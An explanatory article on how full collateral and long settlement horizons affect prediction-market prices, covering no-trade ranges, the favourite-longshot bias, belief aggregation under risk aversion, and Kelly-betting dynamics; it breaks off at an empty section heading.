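# Locked-up capital and long-dated bets in prediction markets and forecast aggregation

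## How a prediction contract works and why it ties up money

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events, such as who will win an election or whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June. A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Until then its price changes as people trade, and newspapers, companies and researchers read that price as a running estimate of how likely the event is. The two largest exchanges are Kalshi, which is regulated by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain and takes traders from around the world. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) counts purchases of about $24.6 billion on Polymarket alone between November 2022 and March 2026.

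Traders pay when they trade, but winners collect only after the event. The wait is an evening for a football match and most of a decade for a question about 2035, and during that time the trader cannot invest the money elsewhere or use it for another bet. A trader who counts that cost will pay less for a dollar the later it arrives, so the price of a long-dated contract reflects both what traders believe and the return they require for waiting.

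### The contract and the dollar behind it

Contracts come in pairs. Kalshi's *Working with Event Contracts* gives an example in which one user pays $0.60 for a YES contract because the exchange has found another user willing to pay $0.40 for the matching NO. Their payments make up the $1 that one of them will collect. If the price of YES is p, the YES buyer puts up p and the NO buyer puts up 1 − p. Together they fund a complete set, one YES share plus one NO share, which is worth exactly $1 whatever happens.

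Betting against an event therefore costs money too, and nearly the whole dollar when the event looks unlikely. At p = 0.05, a sceptic must put up 95 cents for the chance to win five.

Users set these prices through an order book, a list of offers waiting to be accepted. If the cheapest YES costs 40 cents, somebody is waiting to pay 60 cents for a NO. The cheapest YES and the cheapest NO always add up to a little more than $1, and the excess is the spread. Kalshi says the spread can be as small as one cent and is sometimes more than fifty. A wide spread makes it expensive to get out of a bet early.

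Traders don't have to hold a contract until the question closes. On Polymarket, a trader who bought YES at $0.40 can sell it at $0.70 and keep the 30-cent gain. But the sale doesn't release the dollar backing the contract. The buyer pays the seller 70 cents, and now the buyer's money is tied up instead. The dollar is released early only if one person holds both a YES and a NO on the same question and redeems them together, which Polymarket calls a merge. Otherwise it stays locked up until the question closes, no matter who holds the contracts.

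The wait ends with resolution, the ruling on what happened, and settlement, when winners can take their money. They usually come close together, but a ruling can be late, and it can be something other than YES or NO. Some Polymarket contracts can resolve to a split payout, in which each side redeems its shares for part of the dollar. Under a rule filing Kalshi made with the CFTC, the exchange decides on a fair division between the two sides if missing data make the outcome impossible to determine. The same filing lets Kalshi move a contract's expiration date if nobody can measure the outcome on the original one. The horizon of a trade, the time from the trade to the payment that settles it, is therefore partly a guess when the trader buys.

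### Why the exchange keeps the whole dollar

Collateral is money that the platform holds until settlement so that it can pay the winning side. On both big exchanges, the collateral equals the full payout. Polymarket's *How Positions Work* describes every YES and NO pair as backed by exactly $1, locked in the software that issues the shares. Kalshi Klear, the clearing house that holds Kalshi's collateral and pays its winners, required full collateral for every trade at all times in its 2025 rulebook. A broker has to set aside a customer's money when the customer places an order, before anyone has taken the other side. The clearing house may invest the collateral in US government debt, and it keeps any earnings it does not pay to members.

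A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Unlike the buyer of a prediction contract, a futures trader typically deposits only 2 to 10 percent of the contract's value, according to the CFTC's *Economic Purpose of Futures Markets and How They Work*. This deposit, called the margin, guarantees that the trader will meet their obligations and is not a part payment.

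In an example from CME Group, which runs the largest US futures exchanges, a trader buys a contract on the S&P 500 share index at 1,050 points. Each point is worth $50, so the position is worth $52,500, and the trader deposits $4,000. If the index falls ten points the next day, $500 leaves the account that evening. If the balance drops below $3,200, which would take a total fall of 17 points, the trader must bring it back up to $4,000. By contrast, two people trading prediction contracts that pay $52,500 would have to deposit the full $52,500 between them and leave it there.

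Daily collection makes the small deposit safe. A share index seldom moves far enough in a day to wipe out the margin, so the clearing house can collect a loss, or close the position, before the debt exceeds the deposit. But an event contract can trade at 60 cents and be worthless five minutes later, when a court rules or a candidate withdraws. A clearing house that held only five cents against it would have to recover the other 55 from the loser. Holding the full dollar means it never has to collect from a loser, which is the reason Kalshi Klear gives for keeping no reserve against defaults. Full collateral also means that nobody can lose more than they put in.

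Whether to relax the rule is disputed. In May 2026, two US senators urged the CFTC to ban all margin on event contracts, warning that bettors could lose more than they had staked (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). In September, Kalshi applied for permission to offer margin trading. Hoffman (2026) reported in *Kalshi to allow trading on borrowed funds* that the request excluded sports, culture and "mentions" (bets on whether somebody will say a given word). Tupikova (2026) wrote in *Kalshi Asks the CFTC to Let Institutions Trade Event Contracts on Margin* that it covered only a few large traders.

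### Reading the price as a probability

The case for treating a price as a probability rests on expected profit. Let q be the probability a trader gives the event. A YES share costs p and pays $1 if the event happens, so the trader's expected profit is q − p. For a NO share, it is p − q. Traders who think the event is likelier than the price implies have a reason to buy YES, which pushes the price up, and those who think it less likely have a reason to buy NO, which pushes it down. The price should settle somewhere in the middle of traders' beliefs. This argument leaves out time and how much money each trader has.

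A market is well calibrated if its prices match the frequency of events, so that contracts trading at 62 cents pay out about 62% of the time. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) takes this example from the evening of the 2024 US presidential election. Le's data from Kalshi and Polymarket show that contracts at the same price can pay out at different rates. At 75 cents, political contracts on Kalshi paid out about 89% of the time and weather contracts about 69%.

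The figure for political markets is an example of the favourite-longshot bias, an old finding from racetracks. Likely events (favourites) trade too low and unlikely events (longshots) trade too high, so prices are too close to 50%. A bettor who buys longshots therefore loses more per dollar than one who buys favourites. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe calculated what every purchase on Polymarket would have earned if held to resolution. Purchases below 10 cents would have lost 19.3 cents per dollar spent, and purchases at 90 cents or more would have gained 0.83 cents.

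The longshot figure is uncertain because its confidence interval includes zero and it depends on how the contracts are weighted. The loss shrinks to 6.3 cents if every contract counts equally, and becomes a gain of 4.1 cents if related contracts (such as all the candidates in one election) are grouped first and each group counts equally. The gain on favourites is steadier, but the calculation ignores how long the money is tied up, and a return of 0.83% is excellent over a day but poor over a year. People have attributed the bias to misjudged odds, a taste for long shots and differences in information. Traders who want compensation for waiting would also pay less for favourites, so a lean towards 50% is not enough to identify the cause.

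Calibration is also a weak test of skill. About 38% of the resolved Kalshi contracts in Le's data ended in YES, so a forecaster who answered "38%" to every question would have had perfect calibration without knowing anything about the events. Scoring rules are stricter because they grade each forecast against its outcome. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so the same forecast scores ln 0.7 = −0.36, and closer to zero is better. Even for a confident mistake, the Brier score can get no worse than 1, while the logarithmic score has no floor. A forecaster who calls something impossible and sees it happen gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity.

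Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect the best score from reporting what they believe. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports r expects a score of q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r². The derivative with respect to r is 2(r − q), so the expected score is lowest when r = q.

Three ways of collecting forecasts matter here: order books, automated market makers and polls without stakes. An order book needs a willing opponent for every trade, and on obscure or distant questions there may be none. An automated market maker is a program that always quotes a price, so traders don't have to wait for an opponent. It adjusts the price by formula as people trade, using money from a sponsor who accepts a limited loss. In a poll on a site such as Metaculus, forecasters enter probabilities, the site combines them, and everyone receives a score after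 the question resolves. A poll ties up no money, but a forecaster on a ten-year question still waits ten years for the score.

### Ten cents tomorrow or in five years

Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, illustrates the cost of waiting with a trader who believes an event has a probability of 0.60 and finds the contract at $0.50. If she buys and holds, she expects to earn ten cents per share. If the market settles tomorrow, that is a 20% return overnight. If it settles in five years, she still expects ten cents, because a winning share pays $1 whenever the market settles. The wait does change the outside return, R, which is what $1 would have grown to elsewhere over the same period. The comparison below uses a bond that pays 4% a year.

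| Horizon | Expected profit on the contract | Profit on the same 50 cents at 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 cents | 0.005 cents |
| 1 year | 10 cents | 2.0 cents |
| 2 years | 10 cents | 4.1 cents |
| 5 years | 10 cents | 10.8 cents |
| 10 years | 10 cents | 24.0 cents |

After about four years and eight months, the bond is worth more than the contract's expected payout, and it does not carry the 40% chance, by Maresca's estimate, of losing everything. Compared with a portfolio of shares that gains 50% in five years, which she considers plausible, the contract's expected payout falls 15 cents short. So she does not buy, and the price does not move to reflect what she knows, though she is as sure as before that it is wrong. Economists say traders are in a no-trade range when their beliefs are too close to the price for a trade to beat the outside return.

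She might avoid most of the wait by selling early. If a poll due next month will convince other people that the probability is 0.60, she can buy now and sell then. But somebody has to buy from her, and a person who pays 59 cents for a contract worth 60 in expectation would tie up that money until the contract settles for an expected gain of only one cent. Selling early works for news that will soon be public, but it does little for a trader whose evidence will persuade nobody until the event itself.

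Three limits hold back a long-dated market, and they need different remedies. The table shows one of them, the cost of waiting, which applies even when nobody doubts the outcome. The blog post *The present value of a bet's payoff* calculates that if a bank pays 2% interest, a certain dollar one year away is worth 98.04 cents today. A contract priced at 98 cents may therefore be hardly worth buying even if it is certain to pay out. Kalshi and Polymarket now both offer interest on open positions, which directly addresses this limit.

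A trader's limited bankroll would matter even if money earned nothing elsewhere. A trader with $1,000 can buy 2,000 shares at 50 cents, but then she can't act on any other wrong prices she sees until those shares settle or she finds a buyer. Someone with $1 million and worse judgement can buy a thousand times as many shares. Full collateral makes the problem worse because a trader can't stake more than she has, however confident she is. A long horizon adds to it by tying up each dollar for years.

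The last limit concerns questions that resolve very late or never. An exchange can pay interest to compensate traders for a known wait of five years, but interest doesn't help if no one will be able to judge the question, or if the event would leave the winner unable to collect the money or with no use for it.

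## The cost of waiting and the beliefs it keeps out of the market

Maresca's trader turned down a bet she expected to win because a bond would have paid more. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, modelled a market of such traders. Earlier models had assumed the outcome arrived as soon as a trader bought. Page and Clemen added a delay between purchase and payout, then worked out who would still trade and how the price would change.

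The traders in the model care only about expected profit, have equal bankrolls, buy at the going price and hold until settlement. Page and Clemen write b for the cost of waiting and treat it as impatience, so a person with b = 1.1 wants $1.10 at settlement for every dollar given up today. Someone who could earn 10% elsewhere over the same period makes the same choices, so the outside return R can replace b.

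### Who trades and who stays out

A YES share costs p. Invested elsewhere, that money would grow to pR by settlement, while the share pays q on average. The trader therefore buys YES only if

q > pR.

A NO share costs 1 − p, which would grow to (1 − p)R, and it pays 1 − q on average. The trader buys NO only if

1 − q > (1 − p)R, which is the same as q < 1 − (1 − p)R.

Anyone whose belief lies in the no-trade range, between 1 − (1 − p)R and pR, does better not to trade. The width of this range is pR − [1 − (1 − p)R] = R − 1, which is the same at every price. Its position depends on the price, because it extends p(R − 1) above the price and (1 − p)(R − 1) below it. These two distances are equal only at 50 cents.

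If the price is 90 cents and the outside return is 10%, the upper edge is 0.90 × 1.1 = 0.99 and the lower edge is 1 − 0.10 × 1.1 = 0.89. Beliefs from 89% to 99% stay out of the market, a range that extends nine points above the price and one below. Someone with good reason to think the event is 98% likely has no reason to buy the contract, even though it is eight cents too cheap. When the outside return is safe, risk aversion makes people bet less but doesn't move these edges, because a small enough bet carries almost no risk.

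Two people can trade only if their probability estimates differ by more than R − 1, where R is what $1 would have grown to elsewhere by the time the market pays out. Suppose the YES buyer thinks the event has a 70% chance of happening and the NO buyer thinks it has a 64% chance. Together they pay $1 for one YES share and one NO share, which will pay out $1 in total. The YES buyer expects 70 cents and the NO buyer expects 36 cents, or $1.06 between them. If their dollar would have grown to $1.10 elsewhere, no price can satisfy both.

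The model also implies limits on the price. Nobody can be more than 100% sure, so no profit-seeking buyer who plans to hold to resolution pays more than 1/R for either side. If NO can't cost more than 1/R, YES can't cost less than 1 − 1/R. With an outside return of 5% a year, the limits tighten as follows.

| Wait | R | Disagreement needed | Possible YES prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.004 | 0.4 points | 0.4 to 99.6 cents |
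| 1 year | 1.05 | 5 points | 4.8 to 95.2 cents |
| 2 years | 1.10 | 10 points | 9.3 to 90.7 cents |
| 5 years | 1.28 | 28 points | 21.6 to 78.4 cents |
| 10 years | 1.63 | 63 points | 38.6 to 61.4 cents |
| 15 years | 2.08 | more than 100 points | none |

Over ten years, profit-motivated trade is possible only between about 39 and 61 cents. Even at 50 cents, a trade requires one person who thinks the event is more than 81% likely and another who thinks it is less than 19% likely. Once R reaches 2, after a little over 14 years at 5%, such trade stops, because someone certain that the event will happen and someone certain that it won't would both do better with a bond.

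These limits assume that the platform pays no interest and that traders hold to the end. Real prices go beyond them. Page and Clemen found the predicted lean towards 50% on the exchange Intrade, but they also found trades too close to 0 or 100 for their model to explain. They suggest that only the most patient traders remain at such prices, but find this answer unsatisfying because nobody sensible should accept less than the market rate of interest. Some buyers may enjoy the gamble, and others may want to influence a number that the public watches. The model also leaves out the chance to sell early.

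### Why prices lean towards 50%, and when they don't

When a contract costs 90 cents, the no-trade range covers nine points of belief among potential YES buyers and one point among potential NO buyers. People on the two sides would also have bought different numbers of shares, so these widths alone don't determine how waiting moves the price. Page and Clemen's intuition, which leaves out the share numbers, is roughly that waiting drives away more buyers than sellers at 90 cents and so lowers the price, and that it raises the price at 10 cents.

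Everyone in the model stakes their whole bankroll or nothing. When YES costs 90 cents and NO costs 10 cents, $100 buys about 111 YES shares or 1,000 NO shares. The cost of waiting keeps out a range of beliefs nine times as wide above the price as below it, but each person kept out above the price would have bought a ninth as many shares. If beliefs are equally common on both sides of the price, the two effects cancel and the price doesn't change.

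The equation for the market price shows the same thing. Let F(x) be the fraction of traders whose belief is below x. The number of YES shares must equal the number of NO shares, so

[1 − F(pR)] / p = F(1 − (1 − p)R) / (1 − p).

When R rises, the change in price has the same sign as f(lower edge) − f(upper edge), where f is the density of beliefs at a given point. The different widths do not affect the direction. The price falls if more traders have beliefs near the upper edge than near the lower one, because a slightly longer wait then removes more demand for YES than for NO.

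Page and Clemen give a condition that guarantees a lean towards 50% when R is only a little above 1. Beliefs must become more common moving up from the price if it is above 50 cents, and moving down from it if it is below. Any symmetric crowd with a single peak meets this condition unless it is centred on 50%. In this model, limited bankrolls keep the price between 50% and the median belief even when nobody has to wait, so the peak is further from 50% than the price is.

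Other crowds behave differently. In each row of this table, all traders have equal bankrolls and only the outside return changes, from 0% to 20%.

| What the traders believe | Price with no wait | Price at R = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven in ten say 75%, three say 40% | 70 cents | 62.5 cents |
| Beliefs spread evenly from 50% to 100% | 66.7 cents | 66.7 cents |
| Seven in ten say 95%, three say 66% | 70 cents | 71.7 cents |

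In the top row, the people who favour YES think it is worth 75 cents, only five cents more than its price. They stop buying at 70 cents and return when the price drops to 62.5 cents (75/1.2). In the bottom row, the sceptics' valuations are close to the price. They will no longer pay 30 cents for NO, so NO gets cheaper and YES moves further from 50%. In the evenly spread crowd, two in five traders leave and trading falls, but the price doesn't change.

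Page and Clemen also simulated markets of 10,000 traders with R at 1.1 and 1.2, once with traders who cared only about expected profit and once with cautious ones. In every simulation, prices were pulled towards 50%, most strongly near 0% and 100%. But the traders' beliefs always came from one family of distributions, which meets the condition and concentrates beliefs near 0% and 100%. The simulations therefore support the result for cautious traders and for larger values of R, but they don't test other distributions of beliefs.

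The lean towards 50% is thus a weaker result than the others. The no-trade range and the limits of 1/R and 1 − 1/R depend only on R. The direction the price moves within those limits depends on whose beliefs lie near the edges, which nobody outside the market can see.

### Money at risk on the two sides

In *Long-Term Prediction Markets* (2012), the economist Werner Antweiler reached a similar conclusion by comparing rates of return. He was concerned with questions such as climate outcomes, and proposed that the operator invest traders' cash for them. His argument starts from the fact that the two sides of a bet risk different amounts of money.

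At a price of 20 cents, a trader who thinks YES is worth 22 cents expects to make two cents on 20, a return of 10%. A trader who thinks it is worth 18 cents also expects to make two cents, but must pay 80 cents for NO, so the return is only 2.5%. If a bond pays 5% over the same period, only the first trader bets, and the second buys the bond instead. The price then doesn't reflect the second trader's view, and it drifts up. At a price of 80 cents, NO offers the higher return, and the price drifts down.

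Maresca presents this as a different explanation from Page and Clemen's, which rests on people discounting future money. The equations that Maresca reproduces from Antweiler nevertheless lead to the same cut-offs. They use a cost term ψ = 1 − 1/R, and the number of YES shares a trader wants is

k × [ln(q / (1 − q)) − ln(p / (1 − p − ψ))],

where k is larger for people who are richer or less afraid of risk. Demand reaches zero at q = p/(1 − ψ). Since 1 − ψ is 1/R, that is q = pR, the upper edge of Page and Clemen's range. The matching formula for NO gives the lower edge. Giving up a 10% return and wanting 10% for waiting are the same thing in the algebra.

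The two models differ in how much people stake once they decide to trade. Page and Clemen's traders bet everything as soon as the expected profit is positive. Antweiler's are risk-averse, so their stakes grow with the distance between their belief and the nearest edge of the no-trade range. In Antweiler's model, waiting therefore drives some traders out and reduces the stakes of those who remain. At high prices, it cuts the stakes of YES buyers much more than those of NO buyers. At a price of 90 cents with R at 1.02, the cost term reduces each YES buyer's demand about ten times as much as each NO buyer's, if they have the same k.

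This can reverse the prediction. Suppose a market has two traders, equally rich and equally cautious, with beliefs of 80% and 95%. In Antweiler's version, the price is 89.7 cents without a wait and 85.2 cents at R = 1.1, so it moves towards 50%. If the same two people bet everything, as Page and Clemen assume, the price rises from 80 cents to 81.8, away from 50%. NO is so cheap that the trader at 80% could supply far more money than the market needs, so the price settles where that trader is only just willing to bet. With a wait, that trader will only buy NO at a lower price, which raises the price of YES.

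Antweiler's staking rule is more realistic, since few people put everything they have on one contract. It also makes the lean towards 50% less dependent on how many beliefs are very close to the price. The size of the lean is less certain. When Maresca extended the model to traders who could also buy shares, it predicted that a two-year contract on an event with a 5% chance would trade at about 11.5 cents, some six points too high. But when Maresca simulated markets with language models as traders, moving settlement from four days away to two years away added only 0.7 points to the average pricing error.

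### Why YES and NO can't both be cheap

Correcting a long-dated price as one would correct the price of a bond is problematic because the discount for waiting applies to NO as well as YES. If a dollar due at settlement is worth 1/R today, a YES contract with a 90% chance of paying should cost 0.90/R, and multiplying its price by R should recover the 90%. By the same reasoning, the NO contract should cost 0.10/R.

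Suppose everybody agrees on 90% and R is 1.1. By this reasoning, YES is worth 81.8 cents and NO is worth 9.1 cents, or 90.9 cents for the pair. But under the rules in Polymarket's *Merge Tokens*, a trader can merge the pair into $1 without waiting for the event. At those prices, a trader could keep buying pairs for 90.9 cents and merging them for $1 until the gap closed. Polymarket also lets users split $1 into one share of each kind, so if the pair sold for more than $1, people would split dollars and sell both shares. Polymarket concludes that the two prices should sum to $1.

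So the most that anyone will bid is 81.8 cents for YES and 9.1 cents for NO. A bid of 9.1 cents for NO is equivalent to an offer to sell YES at 90.9 cents, which leaves a gap of about nine cents between the best bid and the best offer. No trade takes place, although everybody agrees on the probability. The result would be different if the platform redeemed complete sets only at settlement, because a pair would then be worth a dollar due later, and holders could resell both halves at a discount.

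When traders can redeem a YES and a NO share together for a dollar before settlement, any discount on one side is an equal premium on the other. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year* (Neyman, 2025) reports that in late October 2024, Polymarket traders could buy YES on Kamala Harris winning Kentucky for 0.3 cents, an event Neyman gives about a 0.1% chance. The price rose to about 1.5 cents on election day, although Harris's chances had not improved, because NO holders wanted their cash for other election bets. By buying the matching YES for 1.5 cents, they could redeem the pair immediately, so YES was worth buying even if it was certain to lose. Someone who is sure of NO and could earn 5% before settlement would pay up to 4.8 cents for YES, which is the model's lower limit of 1 − 1/R.

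Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, model the price of a contract as its expected payoff multiplied by a discount factor D, which falls as settlement gets further away. If that held for both sides, and the probability of YES were q, YES would cost qD and NO would cost (1 − q)D, for a total of D, which is less than $1. They estimate D from contracts that have stayed at 90 cents or more for a week, and they recognise that a discount on the favourite can make the longshot "mechanically expensive". Their formula describes the favourite's side of a lopsided market but cannot describe both sides of an evenly balanced one.

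Dividing a contract's price by the discount factor D gives pR, the lowest belief that would justify buying YES at that price, rather than a corrected probability. For a ten-year contract priced at 50 cents and discounted at 5% a year, D is 1/1.63, so the division gives 81% for YES. NO also costs 50 cents, so it gives 81% for NO too, and both can't be the true probabilities. The YES figure is the upper edge of the no-trade range, and the NO figure puts the lower edge at a 19% chance of YES. If both parties to a trade at 50 cents mean to hold for profit, one must believe the chance of YES is above 81% and the other that it is below 19%. The trade gives no information about the beliefs in between, where most people's may be.

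Even on one side of the market, a single discount factor may not fit every price. Grant, Johnstone and Kwon (2019), in *The cost of capital in a prediction market*, treat a contract as a risky investment and ask how a cautious gambler's required return changes with the probability of winning. A contract that is almost sure to pay resembles a bond, while one with an even chance carries a large risk of losing the whole stake. Multiplying the price by R to recover traders' beliefs is easiest to defend for near-certain contracts. At R = 1.04, a trader who is sure of the outcome will pay up to 96.2 cents, and if such traders set the price, multiplying it by 1.04 gives their belief of 100%.

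## Limited bankrolls and whose beliefs the price reflects

If bets paid off as soon as traders made them, R would be 1 and the no-trade range would disappear, so everyone whose belief differed from the price would have a bet worth making. But traders would still have limited money, so the price would depend on how much money the traders on each side had and how much of it they would risk.

### When traders stake everything

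Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, worked out the case of traders who care only about expected profit. Like Page and Clemen's traders, they stake everything on the side they favour, and rich traders are no more optimistic than poor ones. If F(x) is again the fraction of traders whose belief is below x, the price solves

p = 1 − F(p),

which is Page and Clemen's equation with R set to 1. At a price of 70 cents, for example, 70% of traders must think the event is more than 70% likely. A dollar buys more NO shares than YES shares at that price, so it takes seven YES buyers to match three NO buyers.

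Suppose traders' beliefs are spread evenly from 60% to 100%, with an average of 80%. At a price of 80 cents, half the traders would want YES and half would want NO, but $100 would buy 125 YES shares or 500 NO shares. The greater demand for NO pushes the price of YES down to 71.4 cents, where 71.4% of traders want YES and demand for the two sides is equal. That price is almost nine points below the average belief, even though nobody has to wait for their money. Manski notes that Mukhtar Ali, an economist studying racetracks, found the same equation in 1977 and offered it as an explanation of the favourite-longshot bias.

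Someone who knows only the price can calculate a range for the average belief. At price p, a fraction p of traders have beliefs above p. The average is lowest, at p², if their beliefs are barely above p and everyone else's are zero. It is highest, at 2p − p², if they are all certain of the event and everyone else's beliefs are just below p. In a 2004 draft of the paper, Manski applied this to a contract on whether Saddam Hussein would lose power in Iraq by June 2003. The contract traded at 75 cents in October 2002, so the average belief could have been anywhere from 56% to 94%. The range is narrower at extreme prices, such as 95 cents, where it runs from about 90% to nearly 100%.

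The problem remains even if traders learn from the price. If they all move their beliefs part of the way towards it, nobody changes sides, so they buy the same shares and the price doesn't change. If rich traders tend to favor one outcome, the equation still holds, but F has to count dollars instead of people.

Manski suggested that asking people for their probabilities might work better than inferring them from prices. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) replied that nobody had claimed the price was an average of beliefs. Supporters of prediction markets say that the price predicts the event well, and Manski had not shown that another way of combining opinions predicts better. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) cites a large forecasting tournament in which market prices were more accurate than the simple average of forecasters' probabilities. The 2004 reply is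 fair, but it doesn't explain how to read a price on a question where no one yet has a record of accuracy, as with most distant events.

### What caution changes

In *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, Gjerstad (2004) made Manski's traders cautious to a degree set by their coefficient of relative risk aversion. The coefficient is 0 for someone who cares only about expected profit and higher for more cautious people. At exactly 1, a person values money by its logarithm, so doubling a fortune feels as good as halving it feels bad. For the crowd whose beliefs are spread evenly from 60% to 100%, his formula gives the following prices.

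| Risk aversion | Price when the average belief is 80% |
|---|---|
| 0 (Manski's case) | 71.4 cents |
| 0.5 | 77.6 cents |
| 1 | 80.0 cents |
| 2 | 81.8 cents |

At a risk aversion of 1, the price equals the average belief for any distribution of beliefs, as long as wealth and beliefs are unrelated. Above 1, the price is further from 50% than the average belief, the reverse of the favourite-longshot bias, because people with extreme beliefs bet relatively more than people with moderate ones. Gjerstad proves the direction of these gaps for symmetric distributions, except for risk aversion between 0 and 0.5, where he relies on calculations. Typical estimates of people's risk aversion are between 0.5 and 1.5. Gjerstad also objects that Manski's widest ranges depend on crowds in which some traders are certain and the rest have beliefs just below the price. With more plausible single-peaked distributions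 of beliefs and one published range of risk aversion (0.68 to 0.97), his prices were within 0.8 cents of the average belief.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, reached the same result independently and called Manski's example a worst case. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls found that about 62% of the public thought he was the likelier winner. Wolfers and Zitzewitz fitted several distributions of beliefs to those two facts, assuming various degrees of caution among traders, and the average belief was always between 54% and 59%.

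Their larger test used a contest in which about 1,300 people per game gave probabilities for American football results. Prices were close to the contestants' average, and where they differed, the price was further from 50%. This is the opposite of Manski's prediction and fits a risk aversion of about 5. But the prices came from a betting exchange, not the contest, so the gap may partly reflect differences between bettors and contestants.

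This is less reassuring when people disagree widely. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also used a survey that asked Americans how likely shares were to rise by at least 10% in the next year. The answers had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and their model's predicted price depended heavily on how cautious they assumed traders were. If people disagree more about 2035 than about next month, long-dated prices have this problem too.

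### Kelly bettors and the wealth-weighted price

A risk aversion of 1 also describes a gambler who wants her bankroll to grow as fast as possible over many bets. Suppose she stakes a fraction f of it on YES. Each dollar staked buys 1/p shares, so her bankroll is multiplied by 1 − f + f/p if the event happens and by 1 − f if it doesn't. Kelly betting means choosing f to maximise the expected logarithm of that multiple,

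q ln(1 − f + f/p) + (1 − q) ln(1 − f).

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives

q(1 − p)(1 − f) = (1 − q)(p + f(1 − p)),

and solving for f gives

f = (q − p)/(1 − p).

If her belief is below the price, she buys NO instead and stakes (p − q)/p.

Maresca's trader, who thought the event was 60% likely and faced a price of 50 cents, would stake a fifth of her bankroll if the bet settled immediately. Staking everything would give her a higher expected profit, but after ten such bets she would have only a 0.6% chance of having any money left.

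When everybody bets this way, the price has a simple form. A trader with bankroll w who stakes the Kelly fraction buys w(q − p)/[p(1 − p)] YES shares, and a negative number means NO shares. These must add up to zero across the market. The denominator is the same for everyone, so the sum of w(q − p) must be zero, and the price is the average belief weighted by wealth:

p = (sum of w × q) / (sum of w).

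The derivation assumes that traders take the price as given. Bottazzi and Giachini (2016), in *Far from the Madding Crowd*, cite a proof by He and Treich that logarithmic preferences are the only ones for which the price equals the average belief whatever the beliefs are.

If one trader has $900 and believes 40%, and another has $100 and believes 80%, the price is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 44 cents. At that price, the poorer trader stakes $64.29 on YES and the richer one stakes $81.82 on NO, and each gets about 146 shares. The stakes differ because each YES share must be matched by a NO share. The blog post *Market Probabilities are NOT Real Probabilities* matches the dollars staked instead. For two Kelly bettors with equal bankrolls and beliefs of 80% and 40%, it calculates a price of 66.7 cents and concludes that such markets are biased. But at that price, the NO bettor would want twice as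 many shares as the YES bettor. The correct price is 60 cents, the simple average of their beliefs.

In real markets, some people have far more weight than others. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, studied election trading on Kalshi in the month before the 2024 US vote. Traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume. In the main contract, those with more than 5,000 trades put 64% of their volume on Donald Trump, while people who traded only once put 73% of theirs on Kamala Harris. A poll counting each Kalshi user once could have given a very different forecast from the price.

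Crane and Strumpf argue that this weighting helped. They compared daily Brier scores for the national race. Four markets without tight limits on stakes scored between 0.166 and 0.185, and three forecasting models based on polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252. PredictIt, an exchange which caps each trader's stake in a contract at $850, scored 0.219. But the national comparison is based on a single outcome, and any forecaster who leaned further towards Trump would have done better on it. Volume also overstates the bankrolls of frequent traders, who can use the same money many times.

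### How money moves to better forecasters

If the event happens, the trader who believed 80% ends up with $181.82 and the other with $818.18. If the two then bet on a similar question with the same beliefs, the price is 47.3 cents instead of 44, because the trader who believed 80% now has a larger share of the money than before.

The traders' new shares of the money match what Bayes' rule would give. An observer who thinks there is a 90% chance that the first trader's probability is right and a 10% chance that the second's is would give the event a probability of 44%. Once the event happens, Bayes' rule raises the second trader's 10% to 0.1 × 0.8/0.44 = 18.2%, which is also that trader's new share of the money. In general, a YES outcome multiplies each Kelly bettor's bankroll by q/p, and a NO outcome multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p).

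Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, used this to compare the market with its best trader. They simulated 100 bettors who started with equal bankrolls and bet repeatedly on the same kind of event. Each bettor had a fixed, random belief between 0 and 100% about the probability of YES. After 15 rounds, ten of which resolved YES, the richest bettors were those who put the probability at about two-thirds. The price closely followed the observed frequency, even though no bettor's beliefs changed.

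They also proved that, for any sequence of outcomes, the market price's total logarithmic score can be worse than any one trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is the trader's starting share of the money. After any number of questions, the trader's share equals w multiplied by e raised to the power of the trader's lead over the market in total score. This share can't exceed 1, so the lead can't exceed ln(1/w). For a trader who starts with 10% of the money, the limit is 2.3, which over 1,000 questions averages a negligible 0.0023 per question.

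Many gamblers stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, in case their beliefs are wrong or the swings in their wealth are too large. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking a fraction c of the Kelly amount is the same as staking the full amount with a belief of cq + (1 − c)p, a mixture of the gambler's own belief q and the market price p. The price is then an average of traders' beliefs weighted by confidence times wealth, c × w. If the $900 trader stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount and the $100 trader stakes all of it, the price rises from 44 to 52.3 cents.

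If both traders stake a quarter of the Kelly amount, the price stays at 44 cents but money changes hands more slowly. A YES outcome then takes the poorer trader from $100 to $120 instead of $182. In simulations where everyone staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price also stayed more volatile and gave recent outcomes extra weight. Caution is still sensible for most people, because their own forecasts may be less accurate than the crowd's. In one online sports forecasting contest that Beygelzimer and colleagues mention, the plain average of all entries beat 99.7% of the contestants.

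### Slow questions keep their starting weights

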